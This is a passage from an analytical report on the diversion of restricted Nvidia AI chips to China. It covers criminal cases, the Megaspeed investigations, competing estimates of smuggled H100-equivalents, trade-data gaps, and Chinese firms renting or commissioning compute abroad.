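Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that the plea agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. The court will sentence him in September 2027. Sun has admitted to the conspiracy, but his plea does not establish that all $2.5 billion in servers went to China or that Liaw or Chang took part. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large and lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the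 United States.

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Its chief executive has argued that the men deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation.

### An order for 750 servers that the sellers stopped

In the same month, US prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, over an order that never shipped. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* traces the alleged plan to May 2023. In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a company in Thailand. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a license for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million in advance.

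Then English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about the compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the Thai buyer was included. The chip manufacturer tried but failed to verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. In April 2024, English placed a second order, for 500 servers, for another Thai company, and that fell through too.

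The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro alerted federal investigators. Super Micro therefore helped expose one alleged scheme around the time that prosecutors say its co-founder was running another. Sellers' checks can stop an outsider with a poor cover story, but they are much weaker if someone senior enough to lift a hold wants the sale to go through.

The investigators also obtained the group's text messages. In one, Zheng allegedly told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message to possible partners because those mentions would attract the US government's attention. Prosecutors need such evidence because a false certificate is a crime only if the signer knew it was false. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

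### Earthmade and the route through Malaysia

On October 1, 2026, US authorities announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small reseller in California. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Lui and others allegedly bought more than $300 million in restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore, naming permitted users and destinations in their documents. Lui faces two conspiracy charges and a smuggling charge, none of which has been proven.

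Much of the money allegedly passed through Malaysia. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving goods, so it is odd for them to pay a supplier such large sums.

In one alleged transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of the alleged conspirators later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. US prosecutors would have had trouble learning this without help from Malaysia.

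Because most exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no license at the time, the alleged lie appeared only in commercial and shipping papers. Earthmade is an American company, which is a reason for caution about the November 2026 rule's exemption for companies with US headquarters.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 in a case that later grew to about $390 million. K Shanmugam, then the minister for home affairs, said that an anonymous tip had started the investigation and that Singaporean companies had sent the servers on to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there.

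Singapore's prosecutors accuse the men of lying to suppliers about who would end up with the servers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, but deceiving a supplier breaks its own law. This makes the case easier to prove, because prosecutors don't have to trace any servers to China. A conviction would show that someone lied about the user, but not where the chips went.

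On July 1, 2026, Singapore also charged four companies. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that investigators had seized assets worth $56 million (probably Singapore dollars), and that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro and may have contained Nvidia chips.

In November the authorities also charged Shi Bingzhe, a company director, who faces 41 charges over 917 servers. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) names the companies as Superphi and NJ Global Financial. Police allege that the two companies obtained the servers from another Singaporean company, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Shi is accused of consenting to fraud by false representation in these purchases. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*,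 also reports a charge of acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct.

Including Shi, the Singapore case involves five people and six companies. At about $281,000 per server, the price in Earthmade's Kuala Lumpur order, 917 servers would cost about $258 million. It is unclear how much of that overlaps with the earlier $390 million.

### Cases in Tampa, Houston and Taiwan

Prosecutors in Florida allege that a group set up a real estate company in Tampa, Janford Realtor, to buy Nvidia chips for China. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, Janford had never completed a real estate deal. Prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s, an older model, reached China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Gerut. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

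A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology out of the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider investigation. Prosecutors allege that before the chips left the country, people at a U.S. warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods with an invented brand.

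Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over AI server exports to China. One of them worked for Nvidia and two for Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips allegedly entered China. At eight chips per server, that would be 592 B300s, a tiny number compared with the hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in IDC's market figures. Those figures did not show whether any B300s had reached China.

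### Megaspeed's growth and ownership

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought more Nvidia hardware than any of the alleged smugglers above. *The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products since 2023. That December, Bloomberg reported that its imports were worth at least $4.6 billion and included at least 136,000 graphics processors. By then, Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

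Megaspeed began as part of 7Road, a Chinese video game company, and had no long record as a cloud provider. It split from 7Road in 2023, but the US government still lists "7Road International" as another name for the Megaspeed companies in Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

Under the headquarters test, Megaspeed's suppliers needed licenses from November 2023 onward if the company still had a Chinese ultimate parent after the split. If the split was genuine, Megaspeed could buy as many chips as it liked and probably rent them to Chinese customers too.

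Data-center capacity provides another check. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s about 14. At eight chips per server, 136,000 chips fill 17,000 servers:

17,000 × 10 kW = 170 MW

17,000 × 14 kW = 238 MW

Cooling would add to both figures. A company can't easily hide a facility that uses this much power, but it can spread the chips across many sites or keep some in storage while it waits for electricity. Reporters have questioned whether Megaspeed had enough data-center space for everything it bought. A shortfall would be a good reason to investigate, though it would not prove that the missing chips were in China.

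### Investigations in three countries

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. Bot Mutiny quotes a joint timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published on November 17, 2026. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, US agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. As of late November 2026, no criminal charges against Megaspeed were public.

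On November 23, Commerce put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, three of them with Megaspeed in their name. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS could not rely on one listing to cover a company's subsidiaries. The seven now need a license for every item subject to US export rules, which BIS will normally refuse. The official reason was a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, a much lower standard than a criminal court applies. The rule contains no finding that any chip reached an unauthorized user.

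One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to a Reuters report that CNBC cited. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his country's investigation was continuing. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) quotes Wong as saying the authorities had detained and investigated Alice Huang but found no basis for prosecution. Singapore is looking for breaches of its own law, so the lack of a basis for prosecution there doesn't settle whether anyone broke American law.

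Malaysia's investigation is narrower. Investigators there want to know whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Import and export papers may help them, but a false export description could hide the hardware's departure.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

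Such a census could be valuable if the auditors match each chip's serial number to the seller's records and check that the chip works. The Super Micro allegations show why counting machines is not enough. Even a perfect match would show only where the chips are now, not who owned Megaspeed when it bought them or who used them remotely. Megaspeed is also paying for the audit, so the result will be more credible if US officials can repeat the checks.

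### Nvidia's changing account of Megaspeed

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to US authorities cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). When *The New York Times* published its report that October, four months after the sales stopped, an Nvidia spokesperson defended Megaspeed, saying that Nvidia had visited several of its sites and found a small commercial cloud of the kind US rules allowed. That description is hard to reconcile with purchases worth billions of dollars. Nvidia may, however, have stopped the sales only as a precaution.

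Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in mid-November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was involved in espionage. Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, under pressure from President Trump. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared the statements Huang then prepared for Congress. On December 1, Huang told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Two days later, in his statement to the Senate Banking Committee, he said only that he had believed it was not doing so.

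The new wording would still be true if investigators found diversion, but it does not admit that any occurred. Huang also dropped an explicit assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws, and added that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

Huang has also changed his position on smuggling in general. In May 2025 he told reporters that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Nvidia loses sales when governments tighten controls, so this admission is more persuasive than the earlier denial. It does not identify Megaspeed or any other customer as a source of smuggled chips.

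### What the cases have in common

The table covers the cases with enough public detail to compare. Apart from what Sun has admitted, the false statements are allegations.

| Buyer on paper | Transit country | False statement | Value | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Company-1" (Super Micro case) | Taiwan, then another place in Southeast Asia | Company-1 would use the servers itself | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Not public; company audits and a US inspection came before the charges |
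| Thai companies (750 servers) | Thailand, as planned | The servers were not going to China | About $170 million, never delivered | Nvidia and Super Micro alerted investigators |
| Earthmade's customers | Malaysia and Singapore | The users and destinations were permitted | More than $300 million | Not public; the evidence includes a statement to a Malaysian official |
| Singaporean companies | Singapore, then Malaysia | The buyers misstated who would receive the servers | About $390 million | Anonymous tip |
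| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Singapore | Not public in detail | 917 servers | Wider Singapore investigation |
| Janford Realtor | Thailand and Malaysia | Janford was a genuine buyer | 400 A100s allegedly delivered | Not public; law enforcement stopped later shipments |

Most of the cases center on a lie about who would use the servers. A seller can check that a company exists and has an address, but it is much harder to learn what the company will do with the servers. The alleged smugglers bought complete servers more often than loose chips, so server builders and resellers had at least as much opportunity as Nvidia to notice a problem.

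Every transit country that prosecutors have named in the table's cases, except Taiwan, is among the five that the November 2026 rule singles out. The cases therefore support BIS's choice of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. They offer little support for Indonesia and none for Brazil, although BIS may have unpublished evidence.

### Charges come long after the shipments

Among the main cases, the shortest gap between the conduct and the charges is about ten months, from the Super Micro diversions of spring 2025 to the indictment in March 2026. English placed the order for 750 servers 29 months before prosecutors charged anyone. The 917 servers changed hands between 30 and 21 months before Singapore charged Shi. The Malaysian shipping companies made their last payments to Earthmade nearly two years before the indictment in that case.

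David Rybicki, a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, expects this to continue. Most investigations take years, so current cases may not lead to charges for several more years.

By the time of a conviction, the Chinese buyer may already have gotten most of the use out of the chips. Conspiracy to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but that does little to deter a defendant who stays abroad.

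Large companies are easier to punish. Gerut reports that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, received a $252 million civil penalty in February 2026 for sending $126 million worth of equipment to China through a South Korean subsidiary.

The delay also limits what court files reveal about regulatory flight. The conduct in the table took place between 2023 and 2025. If the November 2026 rule pushes smugglers into other countries, the first indictments for that conduct may not appear until 2028 or later.

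### Diversion that never reaches a court

Court files cover only the schemes that someone noticed and a prosecutor chose to pursue. Smugglers who succeeded in moving chips appear in them only if they were careless or unlucky. Large orders are probably overrepresented, since a seller is more likely to review a purchase of 750 servers than one of five.

The evidence also tends to come from places where American investigators can get it. In the Super Micro case, payments passed through banks in New York. In other cases, investigators had text messages from people in the United States or help from Singapore and Malaysia. A scheme that used a foreign server builder, a foreign bank and a country whose government had no interest in the matter would leave them far less evidence.

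A country that investigates nothing therefore looks the same in court records as one with no smuggling. Rybicki named Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the Maldives as examples of countries through which controlled technology passes on its way to Russia or China. None of them appears in the table. AI chips may have taken other routes, or nobody there may have been looking for them.

The dollar figures also can't be added together to get a total, because they mix completed diversions with sales and failed orders, and the same server could appear in more than one country's case. Trade records, such as those analyzed by the research group C4ADS, can reveal shipments that no court has examined, but they rarely show who ultimately used the chips.

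## Trade records and estimates: how many chips are diverted

Two 2026 estimates of AI chip diversion differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) documents purchases and shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $15 million. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would cost more than $20 billion. Both figures can be right, because C4ADS counted chips named in public records, while Epoch AI also tried to estimate unrecorded chips.

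Smuggling leaves traces in Chinese buyers' procurement notices, shippers' customs declarations, and resellers' advertisements of stock and prices. Inspectors may also find fewer chips at a company's sites than the company bought.

### Chips named in public documents

Public institutions in China publish many of their tenders and contracts, and some name the chips being bought. C4ADS searched contracts from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, or $30,000 each. The chips were often a small part of a large, mixed order, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia's products.

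C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) gives four examples, but only one is an awarded contract that names a restricted AI chip. In that example, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Two others are contracts for networking equipment and a facial recognition server, and the last is a tender that a university had not yet awarded.

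A contract also doesn't show when a chip entered China. Nvidia could legally sell A100s there until October 2022 and A800s until November 2023, so some of the 56 chips may have come from old stock.

For its second count, C4ADS used trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, a little less than one server in the alleged Earthmade order. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used similar records to trace A100s from a company in Mumbai to several Malaysian companies, but could not find the Chinese company named as a buyer.

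C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because the procurement records cover only about six months and it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention. Similarly, a search of customs records for "Nvidia" or "H100" would have missed two shipments of AI servers seized in Malaysia in 2026. The sender had declared one as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), and the other as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

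Even a large set of procurement records may not show how many chips were diverted. C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for a *New York Times* investigation in 2024. A later *Times* review of 3,800 records from 2019 to 2025 found about 500 attempts by Chinese military units to get Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. Those records show demand but not whether the chips were delivered, and the earliest are older than the controls. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* notes that official procurement data also conceal some purchasers' names, which generally points to a sensitive state-controlled organization.

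### Converting dollars and chips to one unit

Some estimates are in dollars and others in chips of different generations, so researchers often convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A B200 is worth about 2.3 H100e and an A100 about 0.3. For these chips, dividing the chip's TPP by the H100's gives the same result.

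Prices are less reliable. In the Earthmade order, each chip cost about $35,000 as part of a server. A smuggler quoted in news reports sold 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, and Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice the manufacturer's. At $35,000 each, $1 billion buys about 29,000 H100s, but at $50,000 it buys 20,000.

If each chip cost $35,000, C4ADS's 50 shipments contained about 380 chips. With the 56 university purchases, the total is roughly 440 H100e if all the chips were H100s. That is less than the 757 H100s that a single foreign data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a license.

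Prices can also be a clue to how many chips are available. A high markup suggests scarcity. In September 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which could mean they were plentiful there. But weak demand would also lower rents, so prices alone can't show how many chips there are.

### Estimates from the resale market

Reselling restricted chips inside China is legal, so many sellers advertise openly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that listings with stated stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards. These figures imply a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024,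 though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and several can advertise the same chips before any of them has bought the chips.

Offers from abroad have the same weakness. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* describes a Chinese reseller that in October 2026 advertised 80 servers with B300 chips, supposedly located in Malaysia, for delivery to Russia through Hong Kong. If each server held eight chips, the post offered 640 chips, more than in all the shipments C4ADS documented. The post does not show that the servers existed or that anyone bought them.

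Evidence of completed deals is stronger. Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress in 2025 that reporters had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 per chip, the eight networks would have sold at least 16,000 H100s.

CNAS estimated the total number of chips diverted in 2024 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and records the range of results. CNAS modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chipmakers, and send some of the chips to China. The results depend mainly on how many of these operations there are and how many chips each one moves.

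CNAS's median estimate was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips provided about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models. The range for that share is 1 to 40 percent, so smuggling could have been either a minor source or one of China's main ones.

The *Financial Times* based a narrower estimate on sales contracts and people with knowledge of the deals. Its July 2025 report, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, put sales at more than $1 billion in three months. One distributor said there was no shortage. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, by assuming that slightly more than half were B200s. Multiplying by four would not give a reliable annual figure, because the US had just restricted Nvidia's H20, which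 gave Chinese customers a reason to turn to the gray market, and nobody knows whether sales stayed that high.

### Estimates from known cases

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One calculation starts with resale, much as CNAS's did, and the other starts with alleged diversion outside China.

The resale calculation multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds chips whose users arranged the import themselves, since those never appear on the open market. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e. The method may count a chip twice if one vendor sells it to another.

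To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI collected allegations from prosecutors and journalists that add up to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of these and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost 90 percent of the total.

The Megaspeed figure covers chips that were sold but not accounted for. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 graphics processors, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could have been in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia had not checked. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between none and all of them reached China. Bloomberg has since reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive (Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026).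 If those chips came from Megaspeed, it is less plausible that none of the 50,000 reached China.

A rough version of the diversion calculation takes the midpoint of Epoch AI's assumptions for each of the two big cases. That leaves about 106,000 H100e for Super Micro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. The other cases add 30,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of what has been reported is accurate and that reporters and investigators have found about 25 percent of all diversion:

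(106,000 + 56,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 614,000 H100e

The full simulation gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, and Epoch AI's 90 percent range runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough version covers nearly all of that range. The result is 192,000 if investigators have found 80 percent of diversion and about 1.5 million if they have found 10 percent.

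Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose 25 percent partly because researchers have estimated detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments.

The rate might be even higher for these cases. If huge purchases attract more attention than small ones, investigators could have missed most smugglers and still found most of the chips. But one undiscovered scheme the size of the Super Micro case would add about 100,000 H100e. And because charges come long after shipments, some schemes from 2025 have probably not become public yet.

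Epoch AI averages the two calculations to get a combined median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That range is narrower than the range from either calculation alone, which would be justified if their errors were independent. But several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Super Micro servers featured prominently in the *Financial Times* report that Epoch AI used for the resale calculation, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

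The estimates also draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, started from CNAS's figure for 2024 to estimate 452,000 H100e for the period through 2025. An error in CNAS's assumptions about vendors could therefore affect all three estimates.

Estimates have also grown as more cases have become public. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report, described smuggling as happening only "to a limited extent". Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 in the tens of thousands. Epoch AI's newer median estimate for that year is 169,000. The 2024 smuggling had already happened when Epoch AI made the lower estimate, so the increase between its two estimates reflects new evidence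 and assumptions.

### From 440 chips to 660,000

The table converts the estimates to H100e. The figure for C4ADS is the rough conversion above, and the others use Epoch AI's conversions.

| Source | Period | H100e (range) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | About 440 | A diverted chip counts only if a document names it |
| *Financial Times* | Three months of 2025 | About 44,000 | The contracts and sources are accurate, and about half the chips were B200s |
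| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | The number of smuggling operations and the size of their orders |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | CNAS's figure for 2024 is a sound starting point |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | About a quarter of diversion has come to light |

Most of the ratio between the C4ADS and Epoch AI figures comes from what each group accepts as evidence. After discounts for doubtful allegations, the known cases in Epoch AI's diversion calculation total about 154,000 H100e, some 350 times the total in C4ADS's documents. The assumed detection rate then multiplies that number by only four, but this step accounts for more of the absolute difference, adding about 460,000 H100e that no document records and no prosecutor or journalist has identified.

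C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership but left the company's imports out of its totals for diverted chips. Including even a tenth of the $4.6 billion in imports would have multiplied the value it documented by about 30. Whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China therefore affects the comparison far more than additional university contracts would.

C4ADS's figures show that restricted chips are still reaching buyers in China through ordinary-looking transactions, but they are a poor guide to the total number diverted. Epoch AI's database of allegations is better evidence that the total is large. If the main allegations are mostly true, they are enough to support an estimate in the low hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents (H100e). Higher estimates depend on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

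Epoch AI's median estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. It would be less than the 350,000 B200s, or nearly 800,000 H100e, that China might buy every three months without controls, based on Nvidia's late-2026 sales. This comparison makes the controls look somewhat better than they should, because the smuggling estimate covers earlier years, when Nvidia sold fewer and less powerful chips. None of the estimates of total diversion covers 2026, so they can't show whether the new rules or the recent arrests have reduced smuggling.

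### Billing in Singapore is not shipping to Singapore

Customers that used Singapore as a billing location generated about 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1 to 2 percent, according to *Malaysia is reportedly tracking the flow of Nvidia chips* (Lim, 2025). Some people have used Nvidia's accounts to reach much larger estimates of diversion, which are mostly mistaken.

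Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue of about $130 billion, or roughly $23 billion, but products worth only about $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion went there. Counting the entire difference as smuggled would imply more than $20 billion in diverted goods, or about 600,000 chips in one year at $35,000 per chip. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 for two years.

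The difference arises from ordinary business practice, since international companies often handle invoices for a whole region, or the whole world, through one office. A company can pay for servers through its Singapore office and have them delivered to a data center in the United States. The billing address is therefore weak evidence of where the chips are.

A smuggler can also use a Singaporean billing address. But the transactions in Singapore's $390 million fraud case come to less than 2 percent of the revenue billed there, so investigators need delivery records for individual orders to find such cases.

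### When trade figures don't match

Every export from one country should appear as an import in another. If a country records importing much more from a trading partner than the partner records exporting to it, someone may have hidden the destination when the goods left.

Juniewicz applied this method to servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would equal about 91,000 H100e at $35,000 per H100, or about 145,000 H100e if the servers contained B200s at $50,000 each. Either figure would make Malaysia an important route, but most of Epoch AI's estimated total would still have to come from elsewhere.

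Diversion would explain the direction of the gap. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to conceal that restricted servers are going to China, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits for such shipments in 2025. The Chinese importer can usually declare them truthfully, because Chinese customs does not enforce US export controls.

But the two governments may also be counting different things. China generally attributes imports to the country where the goods were made, whichever country they came through. Malaysia records the destination that the exporter declares. If a factory in Malaysia builds a server and a distributor in Singapore buys it and resells it to China, China can record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore, even if every declaration is accurate. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reports that Super Micro's new capacity in the Malaysian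 state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles servers there.

Customs categories are also broad. The server category includes ordinary machines that need no license, and the processor category includes laptop chips. Import values usually include freight and insurance while export values do not, but that adds only a few percent, too little to explain why the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one.

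The method can also miss diversion. If a smuggler declares servers as electric components at both ends, neither country records them as servers and no gap appears. If the goods go through Hong Kong, the records may not show where they go next. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* lists Hong Kong as the world's largest importer of processors in 2023, with $61.2 billion, but it re-exports many of them.

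A sudden rise in imports is weaker evidence of diversion than a mismatch. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion in graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Companies were building data centers in Malaysia, local factories needed chips for the servers they export, and buyers wanted to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May. Each of these would raise imports even without the rerouting to China that some observers inferred.

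Even basic trade figures can differ between sources. TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.87 billion, and both cite the same Taiwanese agency. The difference for that one month is larger than the total value of the Singapore fraud case.

Investigators could narrow the explanations by comparing Malaysia's exports to Singapore and Hong Kong with China's imports, or by calculating the value per kilogram, since an AI server costs far more than an ordinary one of similar weight. To prove diversion, they would still have to match particular machines to a buyer. Trade data also don't record a Chinese company's use of chips that stay in Malaysia, because no goods cross the border after the servers arrive.

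## Reports on offshore data centers: how customers move

Customs records don't show who uses a server after it reaches its data center. Most public knowledge about Chinese companies' use of chips abroad comes from newspapers, whose reporters rely on contracts, bankers and unnamed employees. In the arrangements these reporters describe, a company rents chips from a foreign cloud provider, has a foreign subsidiary buy them, or commissions someone else to build a data center for it.

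### Renting, buying and commissioning

A cloud provider owns the chips it rents out and usually serves many customers. When a Chinese group's subsidiary buys chips, the group owns them and can use them for as long as they work.

Commissioning lies between the two. The Chinese company promises to lease a large amount of computing power for several years. A cloud company uses that promise to borrow from a bank against the expected rent, then buys servers and installs them in a data center, which often belongs to yet another company. The arrangement is formally a rental, but nobody would have bought the chips without the Chinese customer.

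| Arrangement | Before November 2023 | November 2023 to November 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting from a foreign provider | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Needs a license above the threshold |
| Buying through a foreign subsidiary | Lawful in most countries | Needed a license, though some exporters may have thought otherwise from May 2025 to May 2026 | Needs a license |
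| Commissioning a third party | Generally lawful | Lawful if the third party was the real owner and had no Chinese parent | Needs a license above the threshold |

Military work was the main exception for rented chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that exporters might need a license if they knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

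A commissioned data center can be hard to tell from a disguised purchase. A customer that uses every chip in the building, chose the equipment and has an option to buy it later looks a lot like an owner. Newspapers rarely see the whole contract, so they can seldom determine which kind of deal it is.

### Reported cases of training and renting abroad

Some rentals were small. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had used a Chinese intermediary to buy an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s for 200,000 yuan, about $28,000. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that would rent one eight-chip server for about five weeks. Amazon replied that it complied with US law.

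In June 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year's best-known case. Four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers planned to train the model there and take it back to China.

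The Chinese company had first signed the rental through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its resellers began to look more closely at customers, the data center asked it to use a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The rental was probably lawful at the time, but these steps made it harder for anyone up the supply chain to see who was using the servers.

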